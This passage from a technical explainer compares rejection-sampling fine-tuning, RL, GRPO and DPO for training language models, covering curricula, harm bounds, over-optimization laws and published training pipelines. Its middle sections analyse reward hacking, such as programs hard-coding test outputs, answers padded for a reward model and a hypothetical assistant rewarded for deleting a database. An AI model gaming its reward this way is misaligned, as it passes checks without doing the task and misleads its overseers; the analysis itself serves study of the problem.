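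The target puzzles involve finding a sequence on a tape, so pattern recognition gave the model a relevant method. Sorting problems by difficulty alone can therefore produce a poor curriculum. This comparison was also between RL curricula. Running iterated RFT on the successful curriculum would show whether the order of problems mattered more than the training method.

*Composition-RL* (2026) builds harder practice problems by chaining existing ones. It rewrites a problem so that solving it requires the answer to another, and checking the final answer then tests both parts. The next table gives average accuracy on chains of three problems after ordinary RL and after RL that included chains of two.

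| Model size | Ordinary RL | RL with chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models had not trained on chains of three, so the skill extended beyond the training problems. But these success rates were never near zero, and the starting model in the table had already been through RL. Average accuracy also does not show whether the base model could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

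A more modest benefit of chaining is that it can make problems that have become too easy useful again in GRPO. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight responses in a group are correct 66% of the time, and the group then provides no signal. This happens 44% of the time for a chain of two such problems and 29% for a chain of three. *Composition-RL* also points out that a correct final answer usually requires a correct intermediate one, so the reward indirectly checks the first part. Iterated RFT would also benefit from that check, but the reported comparison uses RL on both sides.

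### Solutions from outside the model

If neither partial credit nor easier problems produce a success, a developer can put some or all of the solution into the samples, though the model then doesn't make the discovery itself. A hint in the prompt might name the lemma that a proof needs. A partial solution gives the opening steps and leaves the model to finish. A demonstration from a stronger model supplies the whole response.

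Training with partial solutions shows the effect most clearly. In the ten-decision proof, which the model completes once in 10 billion attempts, a developer who supplies the first nine decisions raises the success rate to one in ten. Once the model has learned the last decision, the developer can supply only eight, and the success rate is again about one in ten. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a "reverse curriculum", which Xi and colleagues proposed in 2024. It replaces one nearly impossible search with ten easy ones. However, the developer needs a correct proof to begin with, and the model relies on that proof to reach the solution.

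A hint can be removed from the prompt before training, as in STaR. The string experiment did the same with its function code. The model wrote its predictions with the code in view, then learned to write them without it. RL did not discover the individual functions, and the experiment measures only what RL added by combining them.

Cai and colleagues combined demonstrations with RL. They first drew up to 256 responses per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They then chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it never solved, and a stronger model wrote structured solutions to all 20. The weaker model trained on these solutions before a phase of GRPO. The team repeated the procedure three times, retesting the model at the start of each round.

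The table gives results in percent on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

| Base model | pass@1, base | pass@1, curriculum | pass@256, base | pass@256, ordinary RL | pass@256, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.3 | 10.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
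| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.0 | 6.7 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 |

Averaged over these models and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues report that 226 of the 538 problems the base models had failed in 256 attempts became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, which implies that the trained models also failed 38 problems that their base models had solved.

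These results call for some caution. The base scores are surprisingly low. Zhang and colleagues measured 20.0% for their Qwen3-8B starting model on AIME 2024 with a single attempt, compared with 0.0% here. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting or from finishing within a length limit. The counts of unsolved problems also do not always match the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems on the three benchmarks, but the reported count is 86.

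If the gains hold up, they could come from RL, the stronger model's demonstrations, or both. The trained models wrote their own solutions to the test problems rather than simply repeating the demonstrations, but they may have used methods the demonstrations introduced. The main comparison leaves out a model trained on the demonstrations alone, which would show how much RL added. It also leaves out iterated RFT after the same demonstrations. If the 20 demonstrated solutions are enough for the model to start producing correct solutions, iterated RFT would also have successes to select.

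### Tests where accuracy stayed near zero

The failures are clearest when a test requires a method that training never rewarded. *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of generated mathematics problems, trained models on pairs of separate skills but on no problems that needed both. After RL, accuracy on the individual skills was often above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed to combine them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which never rewarded combining skills.

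Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training problems introduced features such as gravity or a moving container separately. On problems with new combinations of two features, the trained model passed all tests 60% to 70% of the time, compared with almost never before training. They suggest that a program can often combine two features by merging two blocks of code, whereas a mathematical solution may need a new idea to connect its parts.

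*OMEGA* and the bouncing-ball study both include "transformative" tests, which require a different kind of approach from the one that worked in training. For example, some bouncing-ball problems use special starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path. Accuracy on the transformative tests remained near zero after RL, even though the bouncing-ball model had improved on harder versions of familiar problems, solving 50% to 75% of the easy variants but fewer than 10% of the hardest.

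The models did not train on the transformative problems, so these tests measure transfer. They show that learning a method on one type of problem does not readily lead a model to a different method on another. RL might still succeed if a developer rewarded progress on the new type directly. The first Manufactoria family had also looked impossible until the model received partial credit on it, though PREPEND remained unsolved even with partial credit. The experiments evaluate only RL, so they do not show whether iterated RFT would transfer better or worse.

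### Open mathematical problems

A frontier system that solves an open mathematical problem provides a different kind of evidence, because it cannot have memorized a proof that did not exist. Memorization is hard to rule out for older competition problems. Mathematicians still have to check that the new proof is correct and that nobody had already published it in another form.

Observers cannot tell from a new proof which stage of development made it possible. The system may have benefited from pretraining, supervised examples, RL, tools and a very large number of attempts, and a person may have chosen a suitable problem. Suppose the finished system finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts. The base model might have found it once in 10,000 attempts or once in a trillion. The proof would be the same in either case, but only in the second would the base model have had a negligible chance of finding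 it in any realistic search.

To separate these possibilities, a developer would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts. If it failed every time, the developer could also calculate the probability that the base model assigns to the successful response, token by token, without waiting to sample it. A high probability would be good evidence of sharpening, but this figure is only a lower limit on the base model's chance of success, so even if it were very low, the base model might have another route to the proof. To find out whether RL was necessary, the developer would have to do another run using iterated RFT instead of RL, with the same problems and computing budget.

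## What each method finds when the reward is wrong

When the reward is faulty, training can also discover exploits, which are bad responses that score well. For example, a program might recognize the test inputs and print the expected outputs without solving the problem, or an answer might be padded because a learned reward model scores long answers too highly. Training treats an exploit like any other success, so the limits on what each method can discover apply to exploits too.

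### A limit on harm

Suppose each response has a harm, which is zero or positive. A policy's expected harm is the sum, over all responses, of the response's probability times its harm. One round of best-of-n selection makes no response more than n times as likely, so each term in the sum grows at most n-fold. Therefore:

expected harm after selection ≤ n × expected harm before selection

This holds for any reward, even one designed to pick out the most harmful responses, as long as harm is never negative. If harm could be negative, good and bad effects could cancel out in the base model, making its net harm zero. Selecting only the bad responses would then produce more harm than any multiple of zero.

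For example, suppose a coding assistant deletes a customer's database once in a million responses, at a cost of $1 million each time, so its expected harm is $1 per response. If a faulty reward ranks the deletion above everything else, best-of-64 selection returns it just under 64 times in a million, according to the exact probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derived. The expected harm rises to just under $64 per response, so the limit is nearly exact for a rare exploit with the highest reward.

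The same argument applies to quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's responses by reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes those responses 1/q times as likely, so expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q. A quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same harm limit as best-of-64 selection and a slightly higher win rate against the base model (99.2% versus 98.5%). Best-of-n selection is more likely to return higher-ranked responses, but it sometimes returns one from below the top fraction.

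In RFT, the limit applies to the selected responses, not to what the model learns from them. Across a million prompts like the one in the example, about 64 database deletions would enter the training set on average, and training on them might lead the model to delete databases on other prompts too. However, the developer can search the dataset for exploits before training on it.

### How repetition weakens the limit

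If every round reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly, T rounds can multiply a response's probability by at most n^T. The table shows how often the model would give an exploit that scores higher than every other response.

| Exploit's frequency in the base model | After one round of 64 | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
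| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0064% | 0.41% | 23% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000064% | 0.00041% | 0.026% |

After three exact rounds, the expected harm from database deletions is about $231,000 per response, and the guaranteed upper limit on it has risen from $64 to $262,144. As with solutions, a model that only memorized its selected responses would stay within a factor of 192. A model that learned the trick from a few examples and applied it widely could exceed the figures in the table.

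### When the exploit is already common

With a right-or-wrong verifier, RFT keeps exploits and honest solutions in the same proportions as the base model produces them. Hard prompts are therefore the most vulnerable, because honest solutions to them are rare. If 1% of responses exploit the verifier and 20% solve the problem honestly, exploits make up about 5% of the kept responses. If only 0.1% solve it honestly, exploits make up about 91%.

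RL can change these proportions. Suppose the model has a separate score for one honest solution, one exploit and each of many wrong answers. Under exact gradients, the more common passing response gains faster, as in the coverage-collapse example. The table compares RL with ideal RFT at the point where 99% of the RL model's responses pass.

| Honest solution at the start | Exploit at the start | Exploits among passing responses, RFT | Exploits among passing responses, RL |
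|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 4.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91% | 99.999% |

RL nearly eliminates the exploit where honest solutions are common, but nearly eliminates honest solutions where they are rare. Neither method can distinguish the exploit from an honest solution, since the exploit also earns a reward of 1. Real models share parameters between prompts, so training on several prompts could favour the exploit more than it does in the table's results. This is because a trick such as hard-coding test outputs works on many problems, while each honest solution may need its own method.

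### Why reinforcement learning has no fixed limit

RL also has to sample an exploit before it can reinforce it. A run of 19,200 responses, as in Chaudhry's experiment, would have only a 2% chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit if its probability stayed the same. But once a batch contains the exploit, the update makes it more likely, so later batches contain more of it. This can continue until the model produces little else, so the number of samples in one batch does not limit the total increase.

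A graded reward can also lead the model to an exploit gradually. If a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, each update can make the answers a little longer, until the model writes heavily padded ones that the base model would almost never write. Partial credit helped models find complete programs in the same way.

A KL penalty of weight β limits this growth. The optimal policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose an exploit with a base probability of one in a million earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0.5.

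| Penalty weight β | Exploit's probability under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% |
| 0.03 | 95% |
| 0.02 | 99.999% |

The earlier limit of e^(1/β) on any increase still holds, but it grows quickly as β falls. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that reproducing the optimal policy by rejection sampling can therefore take a number of samples exponential in 1/β. At β = 0.03, e^(1/β) is about 300 trillion.

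The soft version of best-of-n selection that Jiao and colleagues analyse approaches the same optimal policy as n grows, even when the reward is faulty. However, the factor-n limit still applies at any finite n.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The KL penalty can fail completely if rewards have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true utility plus an error and examines how often the error is extremely large. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for stock-market returns.

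If the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy provably earns an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Such a policy only needs to make responses with rewards above some very high level slightly more common. For example, a policy can add about 10 to its average reward by earning 1,000 once in 100 responses or 100,000 once in 10,000. The next table gives the divergence this requires when the base probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e^(−t) (light-tailed).

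| Reward level | New frequency | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can keep the extra reward while its divergence from the base model shrinks to almost nothing. If true utility is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, such a policy is no more useful on average than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

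The guarantee is better when utility and error are independent and both light-tailed. If utility is also unbounded, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that utility and error are independent in practice.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. The responses in the table's first row have a base probability of one in a billion, so an RL run would probably never sample one unless intermediate steps also raised the reward. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

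They also looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model, which suggests a light tail. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit while keeping its KL divergence from the original policy small. Using the best result in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 and the KL divergence by 13.35 nats. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so more extreme rewards could exist.

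A bounded reward, such as a verifier that returns 1 or 0, rules out this particular failure. But with such a verifier, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so exploits remain as common relative to legitimate solutions as they were in the base model.

### Over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy optimizes an imperfect reward model. Because human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, they used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with three million to three billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized the proxy's score with best-of-n selection or the RL method PPO, and tracked the gold score.

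The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

RL: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. The gold score returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak on the first curve, and at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak on the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

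RL needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than selection did, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. This does not make RL safer, because KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with the same proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although they warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

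If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not fall. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because optimization produced responses unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers may learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors depend on quality, because their theory predicts no decline when errors are light-tailed and independent.

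*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits DPO and related methods, which don't train a separate reward model. It measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of scores from a gold reward model.

### Why more samples eventually hurt

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* explains the decline under best-of-n selection in terms of the proxy's average squared error on the base model's responses. The harm argument applies to this average because squared error is never negative. Selection can therefore raise the average squared error by a factor of at most n, and the typical error on selected responses by a factor of at most √n.

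Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, with n samples, the shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most roughly C/n + ε√n. Here C measures how poorly the base model covers the comparison policy's responses, and ε is the proxy's typical error on the base model's responses. The first term falls with n because more samples make it easier to find a good response, while the second rises because selection favours responses that the proxy overrates. The table uses C = 5, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

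| n | Missed good responses | Reward errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They also construct cases in which the loss grows with √n, so no proof can remove the second term in general.

Their correction sets the strength of selection separately from the number of samples. It multiplies each response's probability by (reward − λ)/β, or by zero if the reward is below λ, and chooses the threshold λ so that the new probabilities sum to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no multiplier can exceed 11, however many samples the system draws, so the harm limit is also 11. In the example above, the best guaranteed shortfall falls from about 0.15 to 0.02, but choosing the ideal β requires knowing C and ε.

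In the experiments, the correction helped most when the reward model was weak. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to GSM8K problems lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, by 5.6% compared with a single sample. The corrected method raised it by 0.9%. With a seven-billion-parameter reward model, plain selection raised accuracy by 13.1% and the corrected method by 12.4%. Many differences across the tasks were not statistically significant, and the corrected method had an advantage because its β was tuned while n was fixed.

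More preference data also delays the decline, but the delay grows slowly with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' approach with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and selected among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold score rose roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. In their theory, the recommended divergence budget grows with log M, so doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats.

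Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing samples without training a policy, and Gao and colleagues compared RL with selection rather than with RFT. Their results therefore describe the distribution that one round of RFT tries to imitate, but not what a model learns from the selected responses. A developer could compare RFT and RL directly by training a model with each method against the same faulty verifier, with planted exploits whose starting frequencies are known. Measuring how often the exploits appear on new prompts would show whether RFT stays near the factor-n limit or generalises past it.

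### Rare exploits and rare solutions

The factor-n limit excludes rare solutions as well as rare exploits. Taking more samples, running more rounds or switching to RL can make a one-in-a-million proof easier to reach, but it does the same for an equally rare database deletion that earns the same reward. To favour the proof over the deletion, the developer has to improve the reward or remove exploits from the training data.

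Rejection sampling's limited reach does not protect against exploits that are already common. If the base model exploits the reward in 5% of its responses and the exploit scores highest, one round of best-of-64 selection returns it 96% of the time. RL will also sample it in the first few batches.

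## How teams combine rejection sampling, DPO and reinforcement learning

Most developers use RFT and RL in sequence, and some add DPO. RFT can go almost anywhere in the sequence. Lambert describes using it after instruction tuning (supervised training on requests and good answers) and after RL, and notes that developers have published little about how to order the stages.

### Why fine-tuning often comes first

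RFT is easy to start with because it needs only a sampling program and the supervised training code that most teams already have. The samples also stay on disk, so people can read them, delete exploits before training, and reuse the batch to compare selection rules. Lambert's textbook comes with example code that samples and scores responses to GSM8K problems once. It then trains one model on the highest-scoring responses and a control model on responses picked at random from the same batch. If the control does just as well, either the reward model or the samples provide no useful signal.

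RFT can also prepare a model for RL by raising its success probability p. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO learns from a prompt only if the group contains both a success and a failure. For a group of eight, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8

The formula subtracts from 1 the chance that all eight responses are wrong and the chance that all eight are correct. At p = 0.02, 0.98^8 is 0.851 and 0.02^8 is negligible, so about 15% of groups are informative. At p = 0.2, 0.8^8 is 0.168, so about 83% are. A developer therefore samples about 54 responses per informative group at p = 0.02, but fewer than ten at p = 0.2.

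| p | At least one success in eight (enough for RFT) | Both a success and a failure (needed for GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 57% |
| 0.98 | nearly 100% | 15% |

A warm-up can overtrain the model. A model that solves a problem 98% of the time gives GRPO as few informative groups as one that solves it 2% of the time, and it may also have lost some of its less common methods.

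RFT is no better than GRPO at finding the first successes. If each sample has a 2% chance of success, 64 samples contain at least one success 73% of the time, whether the developer draws them for RFT or as eight GRPO groups. RFT's advantage is that it can train on each success for several passes.

### How DPO learns from pairs

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to learn from preferences without training a reward model or running RL. For one prompt with a better and a worse response, the loss is

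loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))])

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is a fixed reference policy, usually the model at the start of DPO. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The expression in square brackets measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses, and β sets how large that shift must be to make the loss small.

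The loss comes from the RL problem with a KL penalty of weight β, whose optimal policy makes each response's probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(π(response)/π₀(response)) + a constant for the prompt

DPO also assumes that people prefer one response to another with probability σ(difference in reward). The constant is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of the difference. The policy's own probabilities can then replace a reward model, and training amounts to fitting a logistic regression to the comparisons.

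Before training, the policy equals the reference, so the bracket is zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Kim and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the policy predicts the preference with 90% probability once the odds of the preferred response over the other have grown by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. If each response has 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of every token in the preferred response, and lower that of every token in the other, by 5% or 6%.

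One sampling run can supply data for both RFT and DPO. In the divisor problem, RFT would keep the two responses that ended in 91, and DPO could pair either of them with any of the six wrong ones, for 12 possible pairs. With a learned reward model, teams add the highest-scoring response to the RFT dataset and pair it with the lowest-scoring one for DPO. With a verifier, a DPO pair requires both a success and a failure, so the last column of the table above also gives the share of prompts that yield a pair.

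### Choosing pairs by rejection sampling

The preference data for DPO often come from other models. The responses may then differ from what the trained policy would write, in which case the comparisons contain little information about its own mistakes. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2023) proposed a remedy called RSO, which draws the response pairs from an estimate of the policy that DPO is meant to produce.

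They first trained a ranking model on human comparisons, then sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy. RSO accepts each candidate with probability

e^((reward − highest reward)/β)

where the highest reward is that of the best candidate not yet accepted. At β = 0.5, RSO accepts a response that scores 0.5 below the best one 37% of the time, and a response that scores 2 below it 1.8% of the time. It repeats this until it has eight responses. The ranking model then labels the better response in each of four pairs, and the policy trains on them with the DPO loss.

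This is rejection sampling in the original statistical sense, a way to draw from one distribution by filtering samples from another. The version common in language-model training, which keeps the top few of n, is the special case where β approaches zero. With a very large β, RSO accepts every sample. A developer who distrusts the reward model can therefore raise β. Setting β to 0.5 produced a better policy than keeping the top eight did, as scored by the ranking model itself.

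Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of training data on summarisation and dialogue, using a policy with 770 million parameters. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L, a larger model acting as judge, preferred the policy's response to the one in the dataset.

| Training data | Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sampled response (RAFT) | supervised | 53.8% | 25.0% |
| Fixed human comparisons | DPO | 67.7% | 24.0% |
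| Pairs sampled from the starting policy | DPO | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| Pairs chosen by RSO | DPO | 71.9% | 41.0% |

On dialogue, most of the gain came from replacing fixed pairs with the policy's own samples, and RSO's selection added only 1.4 points. On summaries, selection mattered more than quantity, since training on pairs from all 64 samples gave 68.8%. Human raters preferred RSO to DPO trained on fixed pairs by more than two to one on both tasks. However, on summaries they ranked training on the starting policy's pairs below training on fixed pairs, while the judge model ranked it above.

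Training on pairs also did much better than imitating the best response, even though both methods used the same ranking model. The models were small, and RAFT ran for only one round, so the margin may not hold for current systems.

### What DPO can find

When DPO trains on fixed pairs, the model can learn a response it would almost never have sampled, if a person or a stronger model wrote it. The discovery then comes from that person or model, as with demonstrations. The loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so training affects all other responses through generalisation. The model may start giving a new kind of bad answer that no pair penalises and nobody scores during training.

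Freshly sampled pairs correct such mistakes because the developer scores what the current model writes. They also reintroduce the limits of sampling. RSO has these limits too, because its candidates come from the starting policy. According to the theory of Kim and colleagues, repeated DPO in some cases does better with large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, smaller batches as coverage improves, and a large final batch for precision.

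They also propose a sampler that draws half its pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to cover the space of possible responses. In their model, it reaches the target in two rounds regardless of the starting policy's coverage, because the policy no longer has to generate every response. The construction requires known features for every response, which makes it hard to apply to text.

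A developer who runs repeated rounds must also choose the reference policy. If each round uses the previous round's model, the effect of the reward compounds. Five rounds at β = 0.1, each solved exactly, end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.02. Kim and colleagues warn that the policy eventually produces only the highest-reward response, and they recommend keeping the initial model as the reference. Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference, which relies on the same compounding. Compounding makes sense when the reward is reliable, but with a faulty reward it would favour the best-scoring exploit.

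### From Llama 2 to DeepSeek-R1

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models (2023) using rejection sampling followed by PPO. For Llama 3 (2024), it repeated rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Both pipelines relied mainly on learned reward models and human preferences.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline built around verifiable rewards. The team first trained a separate model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its responses were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, the team returned to DeepSeek-V3-Base and went through four stages:

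1. Fine-tuning on "cold-start" examples with readable reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that some of them came from R1-Zero, after filtering and correction by human annotators. The DeepSeek team describes thousands of examples, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a figure of more than 100,000.
2. RL on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
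3. Rejection sampling from the RL model, then fine-tuning. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the dataset as 600,000 correct reasoning responses and about 200,000 other examples. The team trained DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on this data instead of continuing from the RL model.
4. RL on reasoning problems and general requests together.

The DeepSeek team tested the model after every stage. In the table, Codeforces is a programming contest rating, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on general requests.

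| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Aider-Polyglot | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9% | 1444 | 12.2% | 24.7% |
| After cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0% | 1534 | 6.7% | 50.1% |
| After the first RL stage | 74.0% | 1687 | 25.6% | 55.8% |
| After rejection sampling and fine-tuning | 78.1% | 1746 | 44.8% | 62.1% |
| After the second RL stage | 79.8% | 2029 | 53.3% | 87.6% |

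R1-Zero shows that RL can succeed without a warm-up when the base model is strong enough. The cold-start model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was well behind it in mathematics, which the DeepSeek team attributes to the small number of cold-start examples. RL then made up most of the difference.

The retrained model did slightly better on AIME than the RL model whose responses it learned from, so fine-tuning had transferred the reasoning ability to a model that had not itself been through RL. But accuracy on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. The training also included new software data, so the large gain in code editing does not show what rejection sampling contributed.

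Of the pipelines described here, this one's scores come closest to an ablation, but each stage changed the data as well as the method. To measure the value of the rejection-sampling stage, the team would have to compare R1 with a model that went straight from the first RL stage to the second, trained with the same data and computing budget.

The second RL stage ran for 1,700 steps. The team used preference rewards from learned models only in the last 400, because these rewards were less reliable and longer training with them could give the policy time to find exploits, leading to reward hacking.

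### Consolidation after reinforcement learning

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots, describes a similar pipeline. The team first fine-tuned a pretrained model on general examples and a few tens of thousands of reasoning traces, then trained it with GRPO using groups of 16 responses. Many rewards gave partial credit, such as for the overlap between a predicted image region and the correct one. The team excluded a group from the update if all its responses received the same reward.

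For the next stage, the team used the RL model to generate training data. It sampled four responses to each query and applied three filters:

- The final answer had to pass the reward used in RL.
- A language model acting as critic rejected reasoning that was repetitive, incoherent or a shortcut.
- The selection favoured queries on which the retained responses agreed with one another.

This produced about a million reasoning traces. The team, who describe RL as an expensive way to scale reasoning, then returned to the pretrained checkpoint and fine-tuned it on these traces and on examples with direct answers. They restarted because continuing from the RL model would have carried over its narrow range of responses.

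This stage trains the new model on what RL has already found instead of searching for more. If the RL model solves a query 2% of the time, four samples have only an 8% chance of including a success, and the preference for agreement also favours queries that the RL model already solves reliably. The new model therefore learns mostly from those queries.

The restart also lets the developer filter out exploits. Suppose 5% of the responses that pass the verifier exploit it. If a separate critic catches nine out of ten exploits and rejects no legitimate solutions, exploits make up about 0.5% of the training data. Continuing to train the RL model instead would leave whatever it had learned about exploits in its parameters. But a restart doesn't help with exploits that pass every filter.

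In Tencent's evaluation, the finished model averaged 65.6% over 38 benchmarks, 4.4 points above the strongest model of similar size it was compared with. The comparison is weak evidence about the order of the training stages, because the models also differ in data and architecture. The team ran the cycle of RL and RFT once and reports that this was sufficient.

### Combining specialist models

Training one model with RL on many kinds of task can create conflicting rewards. The Tencent team found that short, decisive responses suited tasks such as pointing to an object, while longer reasoning helped with planning and multiple-choice questions. After consolidation, they used GRPO to train two specialists from the same checkpoint, one on continuous rewards and one on discrete rewards, and merged their parameters into the final model.

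Other reports from 2026 describe the same division of labour but different ways of combining the specialists. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* uses rejection sampling. According to *ACLArena* (2026), the team sampled responses from several checkpoints of specialist models, filtered them lightly and trained one model on the results. A short RL stage then targeted safety, style and unnecessary refusals, with some science and coding problems included to preserve reasoning. Because the training data are ordinary text, the specialists do not have to run while the new model trains. However, the new model learns only from the specialists' responses and gets no correction for mistakes in its own.

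*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses on-policy distillation, which provides that correction. The team trained each specialist model by fine-tuning and then GRPO, as in earlier DeepSeek models. They then combined more than ten specialists into one new model. The new model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards those of the relevant specialist. The loss is a weighted sum of KL divergences, one for each specialist. This stage replaced the RL on mixed tasks that DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

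DeepSeek computes the divergence in full, as an average over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the new model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.8 and the right token 0.2, while the specialist gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at that position is 1.36 nats. A method that needs less computation uses only the token the model samples, so its estimate is 2.08 with probability 0.8 and −1.50 with probability 0.2. These estimates have the same average but vary widely, and the DeepSeek team found that this often made training unstable.

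On-policy distillation works much like a process reward, because even a response that fails overall provides information at every token. The new model can therefore learn a long solution before it has ever completed one. This method requires a specialist that can already produce the solution, and the specialists had to find their solutions through fine-tuning and GRPO.

A developer can also average the specialists' parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports merging specialists trained by RL in separate domains, at a scale of several hundred billion parameters. Merging took only a few minutes, and because the specialists were trained separately, the team didn't have to stabilise RL on mixed tasks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that merging requires no new training data but works only with compatible checkpoints.

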